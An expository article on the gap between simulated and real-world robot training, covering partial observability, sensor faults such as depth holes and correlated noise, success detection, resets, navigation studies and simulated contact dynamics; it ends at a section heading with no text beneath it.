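# From simulation to the real world: the sensing and goal-specification problem for robots and other embodied AI

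## What a simulator gives an agent that a room does not

Embodied AI, or physical AI, is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with systems that have a body, such as robot arms, legged robots, drones and self-driving cars. Such a system repeatedly senses its surroundings and moves. Its policy is the learned rule that turns its past and present observations into actions. Much of the learning takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and the things around it move from one instant to the next. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) list safety, cost and repeatability as reasons to use simulators, and add that current ones can run thousands of robots at once. But the finished policy has to work in a real kitchen or warehouse, where no program holds a description of the room.

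Suppose a robot arm is told to put a mug on a shelf. In a simulator, the mug is a set of numbers in memory, including its position, orientation, speed and mass. Together with the same numbers for the arm and the shelf, they make up the state, the full description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. The simulator needs the state to compute the next moment, so it can also pass any part of it to the agent or to the code that scores the agent. *RobotWorld*, a set of 84 simulated robot tasks by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), includes a similar task in which a white mug has to stand near the centre of a table. The scoring code determines success by looking up whether the mug touches the table, whether the gripper has let go, and where the mug is.

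In the kitchen, the arm has one or two cameras and angle sensors in its joints. The mug appears in the camera image as a patch of pixels, perhaps white against a white wall, and the gripper's fingers cover much of it once they close. The arm gets no signal when the mug reaches the shelf. If the mug falls and breaks, the arm can't try again until somebody fetches another one.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to change and has no such clean inputs and outputs. Most of the essay concerns puzzles about agents that reason about themselves, but the contrast also applies to robots.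 A simulated arm's policy is in Alexei's position, while a real arm is one more object in the room and can block its own camera.

### Observations, actions, goals, resets

Observations are what the agent receives through its sensors. A simulator can give the agent a mug's coordinates directly from memory, or render a camera image from them. Real cameras and joint sensors do not directly give the poses of objects (their positions and orientations), although simulated environments typically assume them, as Zhu, Yu and colleagues pointed out in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *RoboInF* (2026) tested whether robots follow instructions faithfully. Its simulator recorded a pose for all 4,960 object observations in the evaluation, but none of the camera-based pipelines under test produced a full pose in metric units, even before accounting for the faults of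 real sensors.

When an agent in a simulator sends a command, such as a target angle for each joint, the command has exactly the effect that the simulator's equations give it. In *RobotWorld*, the physics also pauses while the agent computes its next command. In the kitchen, the command goes to motors, and Aljalbout and colleagues list some of the things that can alter its effect: links that bend under load, play in the joints, and a battery whose voltage drops when the arm accelerates hard, so that the motors deliver less torque than the policy relies on. A mug that has begun to slip also keeps slipping while the computer works out the next command.

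The goal signal can be a reward function or a success test. A reward function is code or a model that gives the agent a number during training, which the agent learns to maximise. A success test is a yes-or-no check of whether the task is done. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) ran current AI models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. It describes a checker that evaluates the goal conditions on the simulator's state after every control step and ends the episode as soon as they are met. Such conditions can involve quantities that no camera shows. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), for example, an object counts as placed in a container when the container supports at least half of the object's weight.

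In a real room, a person often has to judge success by looking. *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025) computed success from distances and contacts in simulation, but relied on manual observation for grasping on the real robot, where measuring distances between objects or detecting contact automatically is not trivial. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, automated the judgement for about the easiest task one could choose, in which a small self-built arm moves one cube between a taped square and a tray, and their camera-based detector still needed three corrections.

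- Because of perspective, the centre of a cube lying in the tray could appear outside the tray's outline, so they switched to the point where the cube touches the surface.
- A cube on its way through the air could look as if it were in the tray, so they required it to stay within six pixels for 15 frames.
- The arm hid the tray at the moment of release, so they added a rule that infers success when the gripper opens with the arm at the right angle and the cube has left the table.

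None of these difficulties exists for code that can read the cube's coordinates.

A reset returns the world to a starting arrangement so that another attempt can begin. A simulator does this by writing new numbers into the state, and these can describe arrangements that nobody could set up by hand. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) start some training episodes with the object already in the gripper in mid-air, and others with a peg partway into its hole. A simulator also makes it easier to recognise when a reset has succeeded. *Leave no Trace* (2017), an early paper on learning to reset, noted that a simulator can compute the distance between the current state and the initial one, whereas a real robot has to infer from noisy sensors whether the two match.

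Telrandhe and Sharma avoided most manual resets by training two policies that undo each other, one to place the cube and one to retrieve it. The placing policy worked on the first try when run by itself, but failed five times out of five when the two policies alternated. Each attempt started with the arm wherever the previous one had left it, while every recording used to train the policy started with the arm in its home pose. Returning the arm to that pose before each attempt took about five seconds and fixed the problem. An attempt could take up to 48 seconds, and they still had to call a person when the cube was out of reach.

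Zhu and colleagues measured how much a simulator's advantages matter to a learner by removing them, singly and together, from a simulated task in which a three-fingered hand had to move an object to a target pose. With exact state, a reward computed from that state, and resets, training reached their threshold after roughly 200,000 samples. It took about 500,000 without resets, and about 700,000 with resets but with a reward learned from examples of success. From camera images and without resets, the policy did not reach the threshold. The counts would differ today, but every run used the same 2018 learning algorithm, so the differences come from what the simulator supplied.

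### The decision process in symbols

The usual formal model for an agent that cannot see everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Aljalbout and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{Z}, \mathcal{O}, \gamma).$$

For the arm and the mug, the symbols stand for the following:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states $s$, every arrangement of arm, mug, shelf and whatever else matters.
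- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions $a$, the commands that the arm can execute.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the transition rule, which gives the next state (or the probabilities of next states) from the present state and action.
- $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ is the reward.
- $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of possible observations $z$, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the sensor model that turns a state into an observation.
- $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

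Since the agent never receives $s$, it works from a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over states that it updates from past actions and observations. A policy $\pi$ maps the belief to an action, and the best policy is the one that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathcal{R}(s_t, \pi(b_t))\right].$$

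In practice, the policy is usually a neural network, and its input is something cruder than the belief. For instance, the camera-based policy of Yin and colleagues uses the five most recent observations.

If the sensors return the exact state, so that $\mathcal{O}(s) = s$, then $z_t = s_t$ and the belief puts all its probability on the true state. The history adds no useful information, because the next state depends only on the present state and action. So $\pi(b_t)$ becomes $\pi(s_t)$, $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ are no longer needed, and the problem reduces to $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$, an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). A programmer can give a learner this simpler problem in a simulator, but not in a real kitchen.

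The notation also makes two of the difficulties easy to overlook. The reward is a function of the state, even in the partially observable version. Suppose the gripper blocks the camera, so that a mug safely on the shelf ($s_1$) and a mug half over the edge ($s_2$) produce the same image. Then $\mathcal{O}(s_1) = \mathcal{O}(s_2)$ while $\mathcal{R}(s_1,a) \neq \mathcal{R}(s_2,a)$, and no function of that image alone can return the right reward in both cases. More observations may help, for example after the arm has withdrawn, but someone has to arrange for them. Resets are even easier to overlook, because the survey's tuple has no symbol for them. Yin and colleagues add one, $\rho$, the distribution from which each episode draws its first state, but writing $s_0 \sim \rho$ leaves out the work of resetting a real room.

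Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the expected total reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, and the reward may arrive only after a long series of actions, a difficulty that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) stresses. The method therefore needs many attempts and a goal signal for each one.

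Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce demonstrations, which are recordings of the task being done successfully, often by a person controlling the robot remotely. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, points out that this removes the need to design a reward. But even with imitation learning, it is necessary to know whether the robot succeeded. Both of Telrandhe and Sharma's policies learned from demonstrations, and the arm still needed its detector.

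### The argument, and where it is open to attack

Put together, the contrast between simulator and kitchen gives an argument about what holds embodied AI back.

1. Simulated agents train on observations computed from exact state, and on goals checked against exact state.
2. Deployed robots have neither.
3. Skill learned with them does not carry over unaided.
4. The remedies cost work for each new task.

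If the premises above, which later sections test, are right, both the learning method and the connection to the world limit embodied AI. "Interface problem" is a convenient name for this connection problem as a whole, but it is not a standard term. Robotics researchers tend to discuss the reality gap (the difference between the simulated environment and the real one) separately from reward specification. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers transfer from simulation in its chapter on data and the representation of goals in its chapter on agents, more than a hundred pages later.

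The claims about simulated training and deployed robots are the safest, but they need some qualification. Not every simulated agent receives the full state. In *RobotWorld*, agents get camera images, some readings from the robot and, in certain tasks, measurements of objects, while the scoring code can read parts of the state that are hidden from them. Both the agents' inputs and their scores are still computed from exact state, however. Laboratories can recover some of this exactness with equipment that kitchens lack. Zhu and colleagues mention a motion-capture system, a sensor on a door, and a second robot that picked up fallen balls.

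Whether skill carries over from simulation to the real world is more contested, and the answer depends largely on what "unaided" means. Yin and colleagues trained policies in simulation on exact object poses, then used them to train policies that take only camera images as input. They ran the camera policies on a real arm without any real training data from the tasks. The success rates were as follows.

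| Task | Exact state, simulated | Camera images, simulated | Camera images, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| Screwing in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% |
| Inserting a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% |

For the peg and the table leg, most of the performance loss occurred inside the simulator, when images replaced exact state. The drawer policy survived that change but failed on the real arm. Switching to images and moving to a real arm are therefore at least two separate sources of loss, and the simulated camera score predicted the real score poorly in both directions. The real results also relied on 80,000 simulated recordings, random variation of lighting and textures, and measurements of the real arm's friction and delays. *MolmoB0T* goes further, claiming in its title that large-scale simulation enables "zero-shot" manipulation, meaning without real data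 from the task. That would count against the view that simulated skill stays in the simulator, but less so against the view that the skill needs help to transfer.

The premise about the work each new task requires looks like the weakest of the four. Yin and colleagues do complain of extensive engineering for every task, and *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning depends on knowing beforehand how to define an effective reward. But that work is shrinking. With Yin and colleagues' method, the user specifies a target object, a set of goal positions and a workspace, and the same reward formula is used for every task. *AnyTask* (2025) prompts a language model to write the success test for each simulated task. However, this reduces the work in simulation. The model's code can call a ready-made function that checks whether the robot is gripping a given object, but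 that function takes the simulation as its input, so it can't be used in a real kitchen.

A better interface would not be enough by itself either. In *RobotWorld* the simulation pauses until the agent acts, yet the strongest model that Yang and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed only 16 of the 84 tasks. Some failures across models were failures of control, such as dropping the object and then reaching the commanded position without it. In others, the agent stopped early because it mistook an unfinished task for a finished one. The scoring code correctly recorded these tasks as unfinished because it reads the simulator's state, but the agent cannot consult that code.

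## Simulated sensors and real sensors

A simulator calculates a sensor reading from the state. A real sensor obtains one by physical means, for instance from light falling on a chip, and the two rarely agree. Aljalbout and colleagues call this disagreement the perception gap. A real camera gives slightly different images of the same motionless scene, so they write the sensor model as a probability distribution, $\mathcal{O}(\cdot \mid s)$, over the readings that could occur in state $s$. They define the gap as

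$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{S}_r}\Big[D\big(\mathcal{O}_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{O}_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

In each state that a real robot gets into, the simulated sensor and the real sensor each have a probability distribution over readings. $D$ is some measure of how different the two distributions are, and the gap is the average of $D$ over those states.

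A single number doesn't distinguish between wrong, missing and late readings, though. A depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows, may report the mug 4 mm too far away. It may return no distance at all for the mug's shiny handle. Or its reading may be correct but late. If someone is carrying the mug at half a metre per second and the image takes a tenth of a second to reach the policy, the mug is already five centimetres from where the image shows it. Late readings also don't fit the formula properly, because they depend on an earlier state and $\mathcal{O}$ depends only on the present one.

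### What simulators calculate and what they leave out

A simulator produces a colour image by calculating, from shapes, materials and lights, what colour reaches each pixel. NVIDIA's Isaac Sim traces the paths of light rays, which gives realistic shadows and reflections. Faster programs such as Gazebo Classic assume an ideal pinhole camera and omit lens flare, colour fringes and the rolling shutter. A camera with a rolling shutter reads out its image row by row, so a doorpost appears to lean if the robot turns during the readout. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) describes sending Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to look for objects on a university floor. Motion blur and rolling-shutter distortion made the robot's object detector miss things as large as wheelie bins. The team lowered the detector's confidence threshold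 from 0.5 to 0.3, which also tends to let through more false detections.

A simulator already holds the distance to every surface, so it can fill in every pixel of a depth image. A stereo depth camera has to infer depth from two lenses. If the lenses are a distance $B$ apart and have focal length $f$, a point at distance $Z$ appears shifted by $d = fB/Z$ between the two images. The camera finds the matching points, measures $d$ and calculates $Z = fB/d$. A small matching error $\delta$ changes the calculated distance by about $Z^2\delta/(fB)$, so the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) measured an error of 0.17 mm at 12.5 cm and 2.71 mm at 62.5 cm for a small stereo camera mounted on a robot's wrist.

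Matching can also fail altogether on blank or shiny surfaces and along the edges of objects, where part of the background is visible to only one lens. This leaves pixels with no value, which engineers call holes. At some distances, holes took up as much as 22% of the wrist camera's image. *PRISM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) links the type of fault to the material. Mirror-like metal tends to return no reading, while glass and translucent plastic bend or scatter the light and return a wrong one. Spot's depth camera did not register glass walls, and the operator twice had to stop the robot as it tried to walk through one.

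Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. Simulators such as CARLA, which is used in self-driving research, model each pulse as an infinitely thin line from the sensor to the nearest surface. A real beam widens as it travels and can hit both a lamp post and the wall behind it. The strength of its echo depends on the surface's material and the angle at which the beam hits it. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, CARLA approximates some real-world effects, but these remain hard to reproduce.

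An inertial measurement unit contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, and a legged robot or drone relies on it for balance. A simulator can copy the acceleration from its physics calculation, but a real accelerometer has a small offset. The robot adds up accelerations to get speed, and speeds to get position, so the error accumulates, which is called drift. An offset of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimated position half a metre off after ten seconds and two metres off after twenty.

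A simulator calculates touch readings from contact forces, which are among the quantities it calculates least accurately. To save time, it replaces detailed shapes with boxes, spheres or convex pieces and checks for contact only at intervals. For the same reason, it often treats contact as happening at single points between rigid bodies, whereas a real fingertip flattens against the object it touches. Simulated touch readings therefore contain errors from the physics as well as from the sensor model, while simulated camera images depend mostly on correct geometry.

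Latency affects every sensor. Communication inside a simulator is close to perfect. In Chua and colleagues' physical setup, a small onboard computer sent images over Wi-Fi to a separate machine, which sent motion commands back the same way.

### Why Gaussian noise is a poor substitute

Many simulators model sensor error by adding a random number to each reading, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a fixed spread. Real errors differ in several ways, and the most harmful difference is probably that they are correlated.

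Suppose a depth camera measures the distance to a mug $n$ times, each reading has a typical error $\sigma$, and the errors of any two readings have correlation $\rho$. The typical error of the average is

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

If a sensor takes 100 readings, each with a typical error of $\sigma = 5$ mm, and the errors are independent, their correlation $\rho$ is 0 and the average has a typical error of $5/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$ mm. If $\rho = 0.5$, the average has a typical error of $5\sqrt{50.5/100} \approx 3.6$ mm, about seven times as large. More readings barely help, because this error never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho} \approx 3.5$ mm. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance comes from an error that all the readings share, perhaps because the sensor has warmed up or its calibration has drifted, and averaging does not reduce a shared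 error.

A policy that trains on independent noise can learn to average it out over successive images or neighbouring pixels. On the real robot, the same policy would position the gripper as if its estimates were more accurate than they are. Comparing single readings would not reveal the problem, because their errors follow the same 5 mm bell curve in simulation and on the real robot. The formula for the perception gap can also fail to reflect it, because it compares the sensors one state at a time. The state would have to include the condition of the sensor to capture an error that persists from one image to the next.

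A fixed spread is also unrealistic. The error of the wrist camera varied sixteenfold over half a metre.

Rasool and colleagues compared the damage from wrong and missing depth readings. In simulation, where they could switch each fault on separately, they trained policies to pick up a cube with and without depth images. They repeated this for three image encoders (the part of a network that turns an image into a compact set of numbers), with eight training runs each. Adding depth images with the camera's measured noise but no holes (missing readings) raised success by about ten percentage points over colour images alone. With twenty times the noise, the gain was still between 6 and 11 points. With holes in 16% of the wrist image, the gain disappeared.

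Policies trained on complete depth and tested on depth with holes did worse still. With one encoder, success fell 27 points below that of a policy that had never received depth. So a team that trains on clean simulated depth and then installs a real depth camera could get worse results than if it had left the camera out. Filling each hole with the nearest valid value restored most of the benefit, but only if the mask of valid pixels given to the network also marked the filled pixels as valid. When the mask marked them as invalid, the policies did not use the depth image.

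The result on holes looks firmer than the result on noise. Rasool and colleagues sampled the noise independently for every pixel, and a cube covers many pixels, so this kind of noise averages out. Their holes are also idealised, because they are square blocks that move at random from frame to frame, whereas a real hole stays on the same shiny surface.

Liang and colleagues tested this on real robots in six tasks involving objects such as shiny cans and a translucent drawer. They trained every policy on simulated depth and varied only how they treated that depth. Averaged over three types of policy, success was 38.9% with clean depth, 53.4% with hand-written random disturbances, and 92.1% when a generative model trained on real depth recordings added the faults. This model predicts where readings are missing separately from how far off the others are. Liang and colleagues consider this separation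 essential, but an earlier generative model without it reached 89.1%, so most of the improvement seems to come from learning the faults from real recordings.

Simulated noise must look realistic without shifting the surfaces in the depth image. *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025) describes a grasping system that transfers learned noise patterns onto geometrically exact simulated depth. When the policy instead trained directly on the generative model's depth images, which contain small geometric errors, its success rate on unfamiliar real objects fell from 93.8% to 57.5%. The noise also has to be learned from recordings of a similar sensor. Liang and colleagues' model generates each frame independently, so its faults flicker where real ones would persist.

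### Looking for a couch in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known measurement of how the perception gap affects navigation. It tested three systems on a wheeled robot in six homes that the robot had no map of, with 60 attempts per system. To succeed, the robot had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed, as instructed, and stop within a metre of it, with no more than 200 steps and 20 collisions.

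The modular system first built an overhead map divided into 5 cm cells, with labels such as "obstacle" or "couch". A policy trained in simulation used this map to choose where to explore next, and a conventional planner steered the robot there. The classical system used the same map but always went to the nearest unexplored area. In the end-to-end system, one neural network turned images directly into movements.

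| System | Simulated benchmark | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | 0 of 10 attempts, in one home |
| End-to-end, version used in all six homes | 48% | 23% |

Gervet and colleagues summarise the end-to-end result as a drop from 77% success in simulation to 23% in the real world, but those figures belong to different policies. They trained four policies and tried each in one real home. The policy that scored highest in simulation never succeeded in the home, and the one that scored lowest did best, so they used that one for the full study. Its success rate fell from 48% to 23%. That is still a large loss, but the reversal of the ranking is perhaps more worrying.

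Their explanation is that a map of a simulated flat looks much like a map of a real one, while simulated images don't look much like real ones. They checked this with segmentation networks, which mark the outline and category of each object in an image. A network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones, where 1 is perfect. The explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the segmentation network that produced the modular system's map had learned from real photographs, and only the choice of where to explore was learned in simulation. The end-to-end version used in the homes also received labels from a network trained on real images, but it took in the raw colour and depth images too.

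The modular system failed only six times in the real homes, and five of those failures came from the depth sensor. Mirrors and television screens produced false distances, or sensor noise made a doorway appear blocked on the map. The simulated benchmark assumed perfect depth readings, so its results could not have predicted these failures. Segmentation errors caused more than half of the failures in simulation, often because the 3D scans had made objects unrecognisable, but they caused none in the homes.

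### Navigation in 2025 and 2026

Gervet and colleagues concluded that policies should not work directly on colour images from the simulators of the time. That advice has not held up well, though better simulators are not the main reason. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on colour images from Habitat, the same simulator that Gervet and colleagues had used. The images first passed through a small encoder that other researchers had distilled from several large vision models. The encoder was kept frozen so that it could not adapt to the quirks of simulated images. On a real wheeled robot, the policy completed 75% of 63 runs, compared with 44% for the same network trained on recordings from real robots.

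The simulated version had ten times as much data. With equal amounts it reached only 22%, so a simulated image is still less useful than a real one. Suomela and colleagues think the amount of data mattered less than letting the robot practise. During training, the simulated robot sometimes followed its own policy into a bad position, and a scripted guide with access to the simulator's state showed it the way out. A version trained only on the guide's demonstrations did poorly even with the full amount of data. However, the task was easier than searching an unknown home, because somebody had already driven the robot along each route and stored an image about every 1.5 metres.

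Other recent systems also transfer from simulated images, with varying success. In *QuadVerse* (2026), a four-legged robot using only a colour camera reached a coloured cone outdoors in 84% of real attempts, compared with 92% in simulation. It had trained in a 3D reconstruction of the test site. *ReaDy-Go* (2026) reports a success rate of just over 50% for a policy trained in reconstructions of three places and tested in a fourth. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), the success rate was 60% indoors and 40% outdoors, but in only ten trials. A delivery robot in *UrbanVerse* (2025) covered 337 metres of public space with two human interventions. These tasks differ too much to rank the systems. Reconstructing the destination in advance seems to help a good deal, but a robot that has to work in any customer's kitchen can't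 rely on having a reconstruction of it.

Chua and colleagues' search with Spot is closest to the 2022 task. Spot found its target in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5%, against 53.9% for the same method in simulation. The difference could be due to chance, since the standard error with 66 trials is about six points. The targets also differed, as the simulated benchmark used six medium or large objects, while the real test included a whiteboard marker, which Spot never found. Spot succeeded in 75% of trials with large objects.

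The failures are more informative than the difference in scores. In 15 of the 36 failures, Spot made a false detection and walked up to the wrong thing. Its depth readings were usable to only 3 metres, compared with 5 in the simulator. It also entered an off-limits area five times, in addition to the two encounters with glass.

### Choosing what the policy receives

Apart from varying the simulated images at random, the simplest remedy is to withhold from the policy the readings that differ most between simulation and reality. The drawback is that more situations then produce identical observations, as the safe mug and the mug half over the edge did when the gripper hid them.

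Depth images are the usual choice. Aljalbout and colleagues report that the gap between simulation and reality is smaller for depth images than for colour images, since shapes are easier to simulate than appearances. Depth images discard colour, print and pattern, so a policy with depth alone cannot pick out the white mug from two mugs of the same shape. A point cloud holds the same information as a list of points in space. It also tends to lose the distinction between empty space and a missing reading, because both are places without points. The experiments with holes show that clean simulated depth still has a considerable gap, so the case for depth depends on imitating the real camera's faults during training.

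Segmentation replaces the colours of an image with categories such as "mug", "shelf" and "hand". This removes lighting and texture, along with the difference between a clean mug and a dirty one, and may also remove anything outside the list of categories. The maps of Gervet and colleagues also merge everything above a given spot on the floor into one cell. A robot can use such a map to find a couch, but not to put a mug on the upper of two shelves.

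Keypoints are a few chosen locations on an object, such as the top and bottom of the mug's handle. They transfer well from simulation to the real world if the detector finds them in both simulated and real images. They leave out everything between the points, including a crack in the mug or a second object in the way, and someone has to decide which points matter for each type of object.

Designers deliberately remove the least information when they use features from a pretrained image encoder, as in Suomela and colleagues' system. The encoder instead learns from large and varied image collections which differences to ignore. Lighting seems to be among them, since the policy completed all 12 of its runs on routes where the lighting had changed. The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what the encoder discards. This hardly matters for driving down a corridor, but inserting a peg may depend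 on a millimetre difference in position that the encoder discards.

### Touch

These choices all concern what a robot can learn through cameras and similar sensors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has built humanoid robots since the 1990s, and his current company makes wheeled ones for warehouses. His 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that the decisive data for learning manual skill are missing altogether. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models are the great successes of learning from raw data, but in each case, he says, engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what people need to understand it. They could do so because telephones, cameras and writing already captured sound, images and language for people in other places and at later times. No comparable technology exists for recording touch and playing it back.

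Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks points out that the robot makers Figure and Tesla plan to train their humanoids on video of people at work, which contains no touch data, and he writes that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough".

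The experiment shows that touch makes lighting a match faster and more reliable, but not that the task is impossible without it. The woman did light the match, though she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

The camera-based policies of Yin and colleagues are a better reply to Brooks. They had no touch readings, yet they inserted the real peg and screwed in the table leg in more than half of their attempts, and both tasks depend heavily on contact. Brooks can answer this, since he accepts that robots can master one particular task but denies that they generalise beyond it. The policies also descend from ones that practised in a simulator, where pushing a peg at the wrong angle had physical consequences even though the policies received no force readings. Watching someone else's hands on video provides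 no such practice. The result is therefore evidence against the view that a robot must have touch sensors to do delicate work, but we can learn little from it about whether watching people is enough.

Simulators could in principle supply the missing touch data in any quantity. But Aljalbout and colleagues list tactile sensors among those that simulators idealise, and warn that a robot trained on inaccurate contact shapes may press too hard or fail to grasp. The alternative is to record touch from people. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records its touch sensor readings, while the wearer feels some of the force at the finger joints. The device does not record the forces that the wearer feels and controls with the arm.

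## The reality gap, the performance gap and fitting a simulator to the world

Even with perfect sensors, a simulated arm and a real one can receive the same command in the same situation and end up in different places. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the dynamics gap, and define it in the same way as the perception gap:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{M}_r}\Big[D\big(\mathcal{T}_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{T}_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

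Here $D$ compares the two distributions over the next state, and the average is over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. The reality gap consists mainly of the dynamics gap and the perception gap.

The performance gap belongs to one particular policy $\pi$. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, the performance gap is

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|.$$

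*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as the simulated score minus the real one, without taking the absolute value, and allows any measure of performance in place of reward. The sign is worth keeping because without it, Yin and colleagues' peg-inserting policy, which did 30 points better on the real robot than in simulation, would have the same gap as a policy that did 30 points worse.

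### Why the two gaps can differ

Suppose the simulated mug weighs 200 g and the real one 400 g. Every prediction that involves the mug's weight is wrong, so the reality gap is considerable. But if the gripper holds the mug firmly and the joint controllers add torque until the arm reaches the commanded angles, the mug arrives on the shelf both in simulation and in reality, so the performance gap is close to zero.

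Suppose the simulator is right about everything except one joint, which on the real arm stops 0.3 degrees short of the commanded angle because of friction in its gears. At a distance of 60 cm from the joint, the gripper is about 3 mm off. This doesn't matter when the robot is placing a mug on a shelf, but a peg with 1 mm of clearance hits the rim of its hole every time. A policy that inserts the peg on every simulated attempt could therefore fail every time on the real arm.

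The performance gap is only informative together with the real-world score. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, the objective of transfer is to minimise this gap. Taken literally, a policy that never moves the arm meets that objective, because it fails in both simulation and the real world and so has a gap of zero.

The reality gap also depends on what the robot does, because its behavior determines which states and actions are included in the average. A slow arm rarely encounters situations where motor lag or vibration matters, so the same simulator is more accurate for a slow policy than for a fast one. Limiting the real robot's speed is therefore one of the remedies that Aljalbout and colleagues list.

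### Errors in simulated physics and motors

Contact is a major source of error. Friction changes with the sliding speed, and surfaces can stick, slip or separate. One of the simpler contact models in simulators treats surfaces as springs that push back harder the more they overlap. If the stiffness is 3,000 newtons per metre, a simulated 300 g mug standing on a table sinks about 1 mm into it.

Many simulators also simplify friction. A contact can resist a sideways force of up to $\mu$ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. This limit is the same in every direction, so the permitted forces form a circle. These simulators replace the circle with a polygon, because straight edges are easier to calculate with. If the polygon is a square with its corners on the circle, the mug has 29% less grip in a direction halfway between two corners than toward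 a corner.

Simulators also advance time in steps. The simplest method, explicit Euler, assumes that the speed and acceleration at the start of a step stay constant until its end. If it simulates a weight on a frictionless spring that swings about 1.6 times per second, using steps of 10 ms, the swings are 64% wider after one second, although no energy has been added. Robot simulators mostly use more stable methods, but greater accuracy takes more computing time, and small errors add up over a long task.

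On the action side, a policy for an arm often commands a joint angle. Firmware in the motor unit compares the commanded angle with the measured one and calculates a current, power electronics deliver it, and the motor turns the joint through gears. Most simulators assume that the motor produces the desired torque immediately and in exact proportion to the command, but a real motor lags. If its torque approaches the commanded value with a time constant of 30 ms, it has covered only 28% of the difference after 10 ms, when a policy running 100 times a second sends its next command.

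The firmware may be the hardest part to simulate, because manufacturers usually restrict access to it. It can contain filters, limits on how fast a command may change, and protective cut-offs. The power electronics add a further delay of hundreds of microseconds and may not respond to very small commands, which makes fine movements jerky.

The drop in battery voltage under a heavy load is also hard to predict, because it depends on the battery's temperature, age and recent use. Simulators rarely model any of this. The effect is greatest for robots that operate near their limits, such as racing drones.

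In *TDC*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much errors in simulated contact can reduce a policy's success. They trained several policies to wipe a whiteboard with a robot arm and gave each 20 undisturbed attempts. ForceVLA, which receives force readings as well as camera images, succeeded every time after training on 100 real demonstrations, but only once after training on 2,000 simulated ones. The success rate of E2VLA, which receives no force readings, fell from 90% to between 30% and 65%, depending on how stiffly the arm resisted being pushed off course. Some of the loss probably came from the simulated images, which both policies used, but ForceVLA's much larger drop suggests that the simulated forces caused most of its loss.

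Their own policy avoids the problem by not learning force magnitudes. It predicts in which directions the arm should press, hold firm or give way, which depends on the geometry of the task. A person then sets how hard to press (4 newtons for the whiteboard) and how stiff the arm should be. Trained only in simulation, the policy wiped the board in all 20 attempts and succeeded in 95% of attempts across four tasks. The person's settings still matter. The policy opened a microwave in 85% of attempts when the arm was four times as stiff in the firm directions as in the yielding ones, but in only 30% when the stiffness was equal.

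### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

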